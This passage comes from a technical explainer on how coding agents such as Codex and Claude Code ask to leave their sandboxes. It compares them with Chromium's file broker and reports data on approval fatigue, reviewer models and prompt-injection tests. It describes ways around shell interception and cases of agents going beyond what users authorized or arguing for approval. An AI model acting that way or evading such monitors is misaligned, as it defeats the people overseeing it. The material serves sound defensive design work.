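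How much the broker protects depends on its list of permissions, as the network service shows. In Chromium's *network_sandbox_hook_linux.cc* (2017), the broker accepts nine commands, including ones that create folders, rename files and delete them. A feature setting determines where they apply. With the setting on, the service can read and watch five system configuration files, such as `/etc/hosts`, and the files they link to. It can also read, write and create files in its own data folders. With the setting off, the list gives every permission for everything under the root directory, so the broker protects almost nothing. If an attacker took over the service, the broker would open the user's SSH keys on request, even though every step of the exchange worked as designed.

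Renderers don't use this broker. The filter in Chromium's *bpf_renderer_policy_linux.cc* (2013) allows some system calls and restricts others, but never forwards one to a broker. Firefox, by contrast, has a file broker that handles `open` for its content processes, the equivalent of Chromium's renderers, according to jld.

The low-level broker is most useful for code that Chromium's developers can't change. A graphics driver, for example, opens files wherever the hardware maker decided to put them, so the broker's policy has to match those locations.

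### Requesting a service instead of a path

Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes the requests that renderers send to the browser process. These requests travel over Mojo, Chromium's ordinary IPC system, and not over the low-level channels that forward system calls. Developers define Mojo interfaces, each a named set of messages with a fixed type for every field. For example, the browser's audio service has an interface named `audio.mojom.AudioService`.

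A forwarded `open` contains some flags and a path, which can refer to anything in the file system. A Mojo message can be much more specific because developers create it for one purpose and write the browser code that responds to it.

For example, when a user clicks a website's button to upload a photo, the renderer asks the browser to show a file picker. The request can specify which file types the page accepts and whether the user may choose more than one file. The browser opens the dialog in its own process, the user selects `beach.jpg`, and the browser gives the renderer access to that file. The renderer doesn't need a list of the user's files, and it can't choose one itself.

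The low-level broker couldn't do this safely. Its rules are fixed before the renderer starts, when nobody knows which photo the user will choose. To cover every choice, the developers would have to allow access to the user's entire home folder. A malicious page that took over the renderer could then open the SSH keys without the user clicking anything. With the picker, the same attacker can only open a dialog and hope the user selects a key.

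A malicious page might persuade some users to choose the file an attacker wants by pretending to be a support site and giving instructions for finding it. The browser also has to check every message for forged values, and a flaw in how Mojo passes handles could let the attacker out of the sandbox. If the browser handles a narrow request correctly, the request limits what an attacker can gain.

However, developers have to write both ends of each service. They define the message, change the renderer to send it, and write browser code that checks it and does the work. For `run-tests.sh`, someone would have to change the script, the test runner and any library that opens files. Without those changes, a broker would receive only the path `~/.config/shop/test.toml`, with the tilde expanded, and a flag for reading. It would have to base its decision on these and any information it already had about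 the target.

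## Choose how a coding agent asks to leave the sandbox

In most coding agents, nothing forwards that `open` call. The kernel refuses it and the script fails. The language model usually reads the error and then writes a request for an exception. Codex also has an optional mechanism in which the shell sends a request before it starts each program. The two kinds of request differ in how much information they give the reviewer and how much access the command gets if the reviewer approves.

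### When Codex makes a request at all

Codex's sandbox mode determines what a command can do. In `read-only` mode, commands can read files but can't change them. In `workspace-write` mode, they can also change files in the project folder and temporary folders, and the network is off by default. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. For most tasks, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page from September 2026, recommends a preset that uses `workspace-write`.

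Even then, parts of the project folder stay read-only. OpenAI's list of these includes `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history, so an ordinary `git commit` has to run outside the sandbox. The restriction is inconvenient but sensible, because a command that can write to `.git` can also plant a hook, a script that Git runs automatically the next time the developer commits.

The approval policy determines what happens when a command needs more access. Under `on-request`, the default, the model can submit a request, which goes to the user or to a reviewer model. Under `never`, the model has to do what it can within the limits. A developer can also write a "granular" policy, which turns five categories of request on or off:

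- running a command outside the sandbox
- running a command that a stored rule marks for approval
- prompts from MCP servers
- requests for extra permissions
- running a script from a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for a particular kind of task

Codex automatically rejects any request in a category that is off.

An older policy, `untrusted`, made Codex ask before running anything outside a set of known-safe, read-only commands, even if the sandbox would have contained it. OpenAI retired the policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, and a session configured to use it now stops with an error. Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* quotes the release notes on the change. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration from September 2026, still lists the old value, probably because nobody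 has updated that part. Without `untrusted`, an approval prompt for a shell command usually means the command needs to go beyond the sandbox, unless a stored rule requires the prompt.

### Requesting to run the whole command outside

When the model in Codex calls the shell tool, it chooses how the sandbox applies to that command. OpenAI's *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics* defines the options. With `use_default`, the command runs under the sandbox as configured. With `require_escalated`, the model asks to run it outside the sandbox. With `with_additional_permissions`, the command stays in the sandbox but gets some extra access.

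Suppose the agent first runs `./run-tests.sh` with `use_default` and the tests fail. The model guesses from the output that the sandbox blocked something, and resubmits the command with `require_escalated` and a reason. If the reviewer approves, Codex runs the script again outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if a reviewer model refuses, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user.

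The reviewer sees the command and the model's reason for it. In a sample request from OpenAI, the command is `cp /tmp/source.json /Users/alice/export/source.json`, and the reason is "Need to copy a generated file outside the workspace". That request is easy to judge because the command includes both file paths. A request to run `./run-tests.sh` is harder to judge because the command doesn't show which files the script will use. The model might add, perhaps correctly, that the tests need to read a settings file, but nothing restricts the script to that file once it runs outside the sandbox.

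Combining commands on one line makes the problem worse because approval applies to the whole line. Suppose the model had written `npm install && ./run-tests.sh` and only the tests needed the exception. Approval would also cover the installation, during which packages from the internet may run their own scripts.

The trigger is unreliable too, because the model has to recognize that the sandbox caused the failure. Codex's developers ran into this in a small test when they told the agent to build a new Rust program and install one dependency. The sandbox blocked the network, so the installer reported `Could not resolve host: index.crates.io`. The model could mistake this for a temporary fault and give up without requesting anything. OpenAI fixed this by changing a few lines of the model's instructions, which now describe such errors as likely effects of the sandbox and a reason to escalate.

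Owen's bug in Firefox had the same result, because the interception didn't recognize one of Windows's error codes and never sent the request. Owen could add the missing error code to a list, but a coding agent's model reads whatever text a program prints, and `run-tests.sh` might not mention `test.toml`. If the test runner falls back on default settings when it can't open the file, the developer gets a page of mismatches between expected and actual results. The model might then try to fix code that was already correct.

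When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code can ask to retry it outside, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a deliberate escape hatch. The model marks the retry with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, and the request goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission process. The developer can turn the escape hatch off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Claude Code then ignores the parameter, and the only commands that run outside the sandbox are those the developer has listed under `excludedCommands`, such as `docker`, which is incompatible with it.

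In both products, the second run is harmless if the script only reads files and compares results. If the first run created a test database before it failed, the second may fail because the database already exists.

### Requesting one more permission

The model could instead request the missing permission and leave the command in the sandbox. For this to work, the harness needs a way to describe permissions more precisely than "inside" or "outside". Codex uses the permission profiles that the example's strict setup depends on. A simple profile for the shop project could look like this:

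```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".codex" = "read"
```

The `:minimal` entry covers the system files that common tools need, and `"." = "write"` lets commands read and change the project. The last line protects the project's Codex settings. OpenAI recommends starting from the built-in `:workspace` profile, which includes this protection, but writing a profile from scratch makes it easier to see what a command can access. Under this profile, commands can't access `test.toml` or the SSH keys.

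Adding the line `"~/.config/shop/test.toml" = "read"` to the first block would make the file readable. More specific entries override broader ones, so this would work even if the profile denied access to the rest of `~/.config`. If two entries name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`.

If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of the profile, so a developer could write the strict profile above and still have a sandbox that lets commands read the SSH keys. OpenAI described profiles as a beta feature in July 2026, but has been moving Codex to them. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists new documentation on profiles and the removal of some older sandbox code in version 0.170.0, released on 18 November 2026.

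Profiles are fixed exceptions that somebody writes in advance. In February 2026, Codex's developers began adding a way for the model to request an exception while it works. Hurd's *feat(core) Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions* describes a first version in which the model could use the `with_additional_permissions` option to request to run a command inside the sandbox with an extra permission, such as writing to a particular folder. The extra access applies only to that command.

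A separate tool, `request_permissions`, followed on 8 March. Mousseau (2026), in *Add request permissions tool*, explains the exchange:

1. The model calls the tool with the permissions it wants.
2. Codex sends the request to the client, which is the program the user sees, and keeps the tool call open.
3. The client returns the permissions that it approves, which may be only some of those requested.
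4. The tool call resumes, and the model continues with the new permissions.

If the model requested network access and read access to all of `~/.config`, the client could therefore grant only the read access. With `require_escalated`, the only way to give less than full access is to refuse the request and wait for a narrower one, which the model may not submit.

The data format in Codex SDK's *Codex.Protocol.RequestPermissions.Response* shows that the reply also contains a scope. The tool changes what the agent may do during the current turn, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* defines as one user request and the agent's work that follows it. A change on 9 March let a grant last for the whole session (OpenAI, 2026). Extra access that the model attaches to a command ends with that command, but a grant through the tool can cover many later commands. A session-long grant for `test.toml` has the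 same drawback as a line in the profile, although it ends with the session.

Either way, the script can't read the SSH keys, which is a large improvement over running it outside the sandbox. The weakness is again in how the request starts, because the model has to work out the path from the error message or by reading the script. Chromium's broker gets the exact path because it receives the call itself. On Linux the error message may be misleading, because bubblewrap can leave a path out of the sandbox's filesystem altogether. The file then appears to be missing rather than forbidden, and the model may try to create it.

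Programs also tend to need more than one file. If `run-tests.sh` reads `test.toml` and then a certificate in another folder, approving access to the first file only lets the script run until it fails at the second. A broker would answer both requests during a single run. Repeated failures can lead the model to ask for access to a whole folder, and a user who is tired of prompts has a reason to agree.

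### Requests for a network host

Network requests avoid some of these problems because a proxy can detect them while the command is still running. As in Claude Code, the request includes a host, and the model doesn't have to diagnose a failure first. OpenAI's sample for Codex shows the command `curl http://codex-network-test.invalid` with the description `network-access http://codex-network-test.invalid`. According to Releasebot, OpenAI fixed these prompts in version 0.167.0, released on 5 November 2026, so that a prompt closes when the connection request behind it ends, and several requests to the same address produce prompts one at a time.

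A user who approves a host name isn't necessarily approving a particular machine, because whoever controls the domain can point the name to a different one, including one on the user's private network. Codex looks up the name first and blocks it if it leads to a private address, but OpenAI warns that this reduces the risk without removing it. To prevent the switch, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it had checked.

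In a Codex profile, `enabled = true` under `network` gives commands direct access to the network. A list of allowed domains restricts that access only if the developer also turns on a separate feature, `network_proxy`. Without it, commands can contact any host, even if the profile lists only one allowed domain.

A profile can also allow a Unix socket by its path, for example `/var/run/docker.sock`, which programs use to control Docker. A request to allow one socket is narrow, but it is only as safe as the service behind that socket. Docker's background service runs outside the sandbox, and in a typical installation it will start a container with any of the user's folders attached, so a command with access to this socket could read the SSH keys.

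### Catching the programs that a shell starts

Codex's optional mechanism doesn't require the model to detect a failure. It uses `execve`, the Unix system call that loads and runs a program. When a shell runs a command such as `ls`, it makes a copy of itself. The copy calls `execve`, and the kernel replaces the copy's code with `ls`. The process keeps most of its open file descriptors, including standard input, output and error.

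OpenAI's documentation, *codex-shell-escalation* (2026), describes a small patch to the Bash shell. The patch adds support for an environment variable, `EXEC_WRAPPER`, which makes Bash run a wrapper program, `codex-execve-wrapper`, in place of each command and pass the original command to it as arguments. By April 2026, OpenAI had switched from Bash to a patched version of the zsh shell.

Suppose the model runs `./run-tests.sh | tee test.log`. The vertical bar sends the script's output to `tee`, which shows it and saves a copy in the project folder. The exchange then goes as follows:

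1. Codex starts the patched shell inside the sandbox. The shell inherits one end of a socket, and a server outside the sandbox holds the other end. A variable named `CODEX_ESCALATE_SOCKET` contains the number of the shell's descriptor for it.
2. The shell prepares to start `./run-tests.sh`. It makes a copy of itself and connects the copy's output to `tee`.
3. The copy runs `codex-execve-wrapper` instead of the script.
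4. The wrapper sends the details of the script over the socket and waits for a reply.
5. The server checks Codex's rules and approvals, then replies with Run, Escalate or Deny.

After **Run**, the wrapper calls `execve` itself. It turns into `run-tests.sh`, which then runs inside the sandbox as if nothing had happened.

After **Escalate**, the wrapper sends its open descriptors to the server. The server starts `run-tests.sh` outside the shell's sandbox and connects it to those descriptors, so the script's output still goes to `tee`. The wrapper stays in the sandbox until the script finishes. The server then sends it the script's exit code, which indicates success or failure. The wrapper exits with the same code, so the shell doesn't need to handle the script differently for having run outside the sandbox.

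After **Deny**, the wrapper prints an error and exits with code 1, which the shell treats as a failed command.

The server gets a separate request for each program, so it can let `run-tests.sh` run outside the sandbox while `tee` stays inside. A single `require_escalated` request would have covered both. The wrapper also sends its request before the script starts, so there is no half-finished first run to interfere.

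Chromium and Codex both pass descriptors over a socket, but in opposite directions. Chromium's broker sends a file's descriptor into the sandbox, to the target. In Codex, the wrapper sends descriptors out to a program outside the sandbox, which can then use the target's input and output. That program opens anything else with the access it has outside the sandbox.

Passing file descriptors out of the sandbox also carries a risk, because sandboxed code may control what arrives through them. If a reviewer allowed `python3` with no arguments to run outside the sandbox, a hostile process inside could send it a program through standard input, and Python would run it outside.

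### What the patched shell misses

The patched shell can catch only the programs it starts. In *runtime: prepend zsh fork bin dir to PATH* (May 2026), the Codex developer Bolin described a case in which the shell starts Python, which then starts a shell script. Codex can intercept the commands in that script only if the script runs under the patched zsh and still has the wrapper's settings and the open socket. Many scripts begin with a line that tells the system to look for `zsh` in the search path, so Bolin put the patched copy's folder first in the search path. If the system's own zsh ran the script instead, a command that needed more access would stay in the sandbox, where it might fail, and Codex would never receive a request.

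A script that names `/bin/zsh` directly bypasses the patched copy, as does a program that calls `execve` without a shell. The shell also opens some files itself. In `./run-tests.sh > ~/results.txt`, the shell tries to open the results file before it starts the script. The kernel refuses the `open`, so the wrapper never runs.

None of this lets a program escape, since anything the shell misses remains in the sandbox, as with Chromium's interceptions on Windows. But a hostile program can easily get around Deny by starting the forbidden command without the patched shell, and then only the sandbox restricts what the command does.

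The socket has to be hard to misuse because an approval sent over it can let a program run outside the sandbox. In February 2026, OpenAI replaced a mechanism that relied on a Unix socket named in the file system. Any process that can reach such a name can try to connect to the socket. An inherited descriptor has no such name, but every program that inherits it can send requests.

For `run-tests.sh`, the larger problem is timing. The server receives the script's name and arguments before the script has tried to open anything, so the request doesn't mention `test.toml`. The server has to rely on a stored rule, permissions the model requested with the command, or someone's general opinion of the script. If the test runner is already running when it opens the file, the `execve` call has already happened, and the mechanism can't intercept the open.

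### Keeping limits on an escalated program

When the server runs a program outside the shell's sandbox, it can still restrict the program by starting it in a new sandbox. Until late February 2026, an approval in Codex's escalation protocol could make the server run a command again, but couldn't include the limits that should still apply.

Bolin explains in *feat: include sandbox config with escalation request* that the gap affected skills. A skill can declare which permissions its scripts need. If a skill declared none, Codex could run its scripts outside the sandbox with no limits. If a skill did declare some, its scripts could lose those limits when Codex ran them again or reused an approval from earlier in the session. A user could approve a script meant to have narrow access, and the script would run with access to everything the user could reach.

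Bolin's change of 26 February lets each approval specify one of three ways to run the command:

| Value | How the command runs |
|---|---|
| `Unsandboxed` | With no sandbox |
| `TurnDefault` | In the sandbox that applies to the current turn |
| `Permissions(...)` | In a sandbox with the permissions listed in the approval |

The protocol had previously used one empty value for more than one of these cases. After the change, scripts from a skill that declared no permissions ran in the conversation's ordinary sandbox, and scripts from a skill that declared permissions ran with exactly those permissions, even when Codex reused an approval. Bolin added tests for both cases.

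Limiting a skill to exactly the permissions it declared could be stricter than the ordinary sandbox. If a skill declared access to one folder, its scripts might not be able to use files that every other command could reach. A follow-up in March instead added a skill's permissions to the turn's sandbox (OpenAI, 2026). In April, OpenAI (2026) changed escalation permissions to the same form as permission profiles.

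With these changes, an approval for `run-tests.sh` could grant the shop profile plus read access to `test.toml`. The server would start the script outside the shell's sandbox, in a slightly wider one that still blocks access to the SSH keys. This is close to what a broker would achieve, as long as somebody knows before the script starts that it needs `test.toml`.

Codex has continued to have trouble preserving sandbox restrictions. Version 0.170.0 fixed bugs in which permission updates and child threads (extra conversations that Codex starts from a main one) lost existing restrictions. These bugs were in different code from the one Bolin fixed, but they similarly let part of the system keep running without its intended limits.

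### Whether interception is on by default

Shell interception was still opt-in at the start of June 2026. Codex packages for Linux and Apple silicon Macs had begun to include the patched zsh in May, so users no longer had to configure its location, but they still had to turn on the `shell_zsh_fork` setting. Bolin (2026), in *feat: gate unified exec zsh fork composition*, added a way to combine interception with Codex's newer tool for running commands. This combination requires three settings so that a company can turn on one feature without accidentally activating another.

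Bolin labeled the combination "under development", which OpenAI's *codex manual* defines as "Not ready for use". An automated review of an early version found that a command that specified `/bin/bash` would silently run under zsh. OpenAI's sample configuration from September doesn't include `shell_zsh_fork` among its feature settings. So a developer who installs Codex and changes nothing should expect requests to leave the sandbox to come from the model, and each request usually to cover a whole command.

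The table compares these requests with Chromium's file broker.

| Request | What triggers it | What it names | What happens after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run outside the sandbox (Codex, Claude Code) | The model attributes a failure to the sandbox or, in Codex, expects one | A command and a reason | The whole command runs with the user's access |
| Extra permission for a command (Codex) | The model identifies the missing access | A command and the permission | The command runs in a wider sandbox, and the extra access ends with it |
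| `request_permissions` (Codex) | The model identifies the missing access | File or network permissions | Commands run in a wider sandbox for the turn or the session |
| Network approval (Codex, Claude Code) | A command contacts a host that isn't allowed | A host | The command stays in the sandbox and can connect |
| Shell interception (Codex, opt-in) | The patched shell is about to start a program | A program and its arguments | The server runs that program outside the shell's sandbox, with or without new limits |
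| File broker (Chromium) | The target calls `open` | A path and the type of access | The broker opens the file and returns a handle |

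## Choose who decides: fixed rules, the user or a reviewer model

Fixed rules suit Chromium's broker because each request it receives is precise. A coding agent usually asks to run a whole command, and whether to allow it can depend on what the user asked for earlier. Codex and Claude Code check stored rules first. If no rule settles the request, it goes to the user or to a reviewer model, depending on the settings.

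The table shows the information each decider would have if the agent asked to run `./run-tests.sh` outside the sandbox. The entries for the two reviewer models are based on Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's documentation.

| Decider | Information available |
|---|---|
| Stored rule | The text of the command |
| User | The command, the model's reason, and whatever the user knows about the project |
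| Claude Code's reviewer model | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups), the project's file of standing instructions, and the command |
| Codex's reviewer model | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and their outputs, and the request |

None of this shows which files the script will open. The user could read the script before answering. Codex's reviewer can also run read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does. Claude Code's reviewer receives a script's contents only if the agent wrote the script during the session, because the text then appears in a tool call.

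### Rules match text, not purpose

An allow rule in Codex is a command prefix, such as `cargo test`. The same command gets the same decision every time, and nothing in the conversation can change it. Deny rules are just as predictable, and Claude Code enforces them even in the mode that skips nearly every other check. A user can also tell Claude "don't push", and the reviewer model will treat that as a reason to block a push. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

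A rule can't account for why the agent wants to run a command. `git push` might be the last step of the task, or it might send private code to a public site, and a rule that matches only those words has the same result in both cases. Some rules also cover more than they appear to. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its tests. A rule for `./run-tests.sh` covers whatever the script contains when it runs, including lines the agent has just added.

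Many users write broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits any program; otherwise, about a quarter of active users did.

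OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. The model can write almost any action as a Python program, so this rule removes the sandbox whenever the model uses Python. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

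Approval prompts lead users to grant some of these broad permissions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In Claude Code's auto mode, a prompt appears the first time the agent uses a file tool to read something outside the project, and one of the answers allows all such reads from then on. A developer who picks that answer so the agent can read `test.toml` also lets the agent's Read tool open the SSH keys, unless a deny rule covers them.

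Claude Code now suspends the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on, including those for all shell commands, interpreters and package managers' run commands. It keeps narrow rules such as `npm test` and restores the broad ones when the user leaves auto mode. OpenAI advises users to write precise prefixes and warns that rules for `python` or `curl` often remove the boundary its reviewer is supposed to guard.

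### Users approve nearly everything

The developer knows things that no rule contains, such as whether the shop project has a settings file in the home folder. But that knowledge helps only if the developer reads the prompt. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the company's August figures. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. For comparison, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read some of what Claude Code shows them, although they may reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

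Anthropic's August article also reports an experiment that tested attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, though approving it never ran anything dangerous.

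The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a reviewer model decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, both allowed the command in 110 cases. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone.

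Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers weren't working in their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers working in theirs might be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product as it made auto mode the default. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous. The headline comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each would have blocked, which matters because a reviewer can always catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall.

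Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes and tasks, so the reviewer may not account for all of the difference.

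### Why a prompt is hard to answer well

Besides being tiring, prompts can leave out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of AI agents and file systems, examined 290 reports of damage to users' files and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` or `./run-tests.sh` looks routine, but the command can do anything the script contains.

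*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals can also reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and that tools shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same answer in future. That is a reason to be wary of harnesses that turn repeated approvals into a stored rule.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared decisions by users, a reviewer model and rules in one experiment. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry, and the simulated assistant handled email, travel and purchases instead of code. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

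Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. In a second group, a reviewer model handled eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, and participants approved the rest themselves.

The third group wrote rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. It blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than the other groups, about 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action and about 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer, although the second difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most decisions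 were therefore left to later prompts, and when prompted, participants approved two-thirds of the excessive actions.

Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and no participant had to answer more than 18 of them. It is hard to describe shell commands that plainly or to keep the number of prompts that low.

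A harness can at least reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic found in its internal use that sandboxing cut them by 84%, because commands within the sandbox's limits don't need approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. The reviewers were simulated, but the result agrees with the drop that Anthropic measured over long sessions.

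### How Claude Code's reviewer model works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in it by default. Auto mode covers much more than requests to leave the sandbox. After checking the stored rules, Claude Code automatically approves most read-only actions and most edits inside the project. It sends nearly everything else to a reviewer model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, whether or not the developer has turned the sandbox on.

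Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. First, a model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the answer is yes, the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, which is to reason carefully before deciding. Because only that instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the work from the first stage, and it reasons only about actions that the first stage flagged.

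The second stage can clear an action that the first flagged, but it never sees the ones that the first allowed. It therefore reduces false alarms and adds some misses:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

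The 52 real cases are "overeager" actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic cases are generated attempts to send private data out.

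Anthropic removes two kinds of text before the reviewer sees the conversation. The first is the agent's own prose. To get a command approved, an agent may write that the user has implicitly approved it, or that the files certainly belong to the user, and the reviewer might believe this. Anthropic wants the reviewer to judge what the agent did, not how it justified it. One example of such prose is a model's reason for running `./run-tests.sh` outside the sandbox, which a human reviewer would read in the prompt.

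The other is tool output, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker's instructions are most likely to enter the session there. A separate check scans this output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection attempt.

These removals deprive the reviewer of some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested a version that included the agent's prose and the tool results, and it did worse on the overeager cases. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested, because it wasn't given the requests.

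Anthropic has since had the harness collect some of the missing facts for the reviewer, which is safer because they don't pass through the agent's account of events. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the reviewer whether any such work exists. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch.

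Similarly, the request to repair the shop project's build clearly covers running the tests, but it doesn't specify whether they can run with access to the whole home folder.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

### How Codex's reviewer model works

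Codex's Auto-review reviews a much smaller set of actions, mainly requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. A second Codex agent, which has no other job, approves or refuses them. Trębacz and colleagues kept it separate because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat the need for approval as one more obstacle.

Codex's reviewer considers an action's risk and how clearly the user authorized it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user's authorization is strong enough. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it reads the agent's visible messages and shortened tool outputs. This lets it check where a job number came from, but can also expose it to text from untrusted files.

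OpenAI illustrates the system's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 needed to leave it and went to the reviewer.
- The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts. Auto-review reduced this to 3, in line with OpenAI's overall estimate that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. The sandbox had a larger absolute effect, because it removed the need to review 9,280 actions.

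The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, while Claude Code's users approved 97%. An approval rate therefore can't show whether requests were reviewed carefully or approved by reflex. The snapshot also can't show how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have refused.

For that, OpenAI used test sets of dangerous actions and measured recall, the share that the reviewer denied. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections. The second figure covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%, although its researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. On the hard version of a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer caught 96.1%.

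Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the turn's last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Why the published scores don't rank the products

Claude Code's and Codex's reviewers were tested on different cases, so their catch rates don't show which is better. Claude Code's caught 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, which used 52 cases from real sessions, and Codex's caught 90.3% in OpenAI's test, which used generated cases. Each company also used its own definition of overeager. The MonitoringBench score counts whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. The reviewer passes if it rejects any action in a sequence, so it gets several chances.

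Both companies have changed their reviewers since these tests. Anthropic's March figures come from a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested it with synthetic attacks. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic commissioned one test of both products on the same prompt injections. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts against each configuration. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so most of the gap comes from the models that do the work. In Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, which suggests Auto-review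 stopped more than two-thirds of those that would have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### When the reviewer lacks the information to decide

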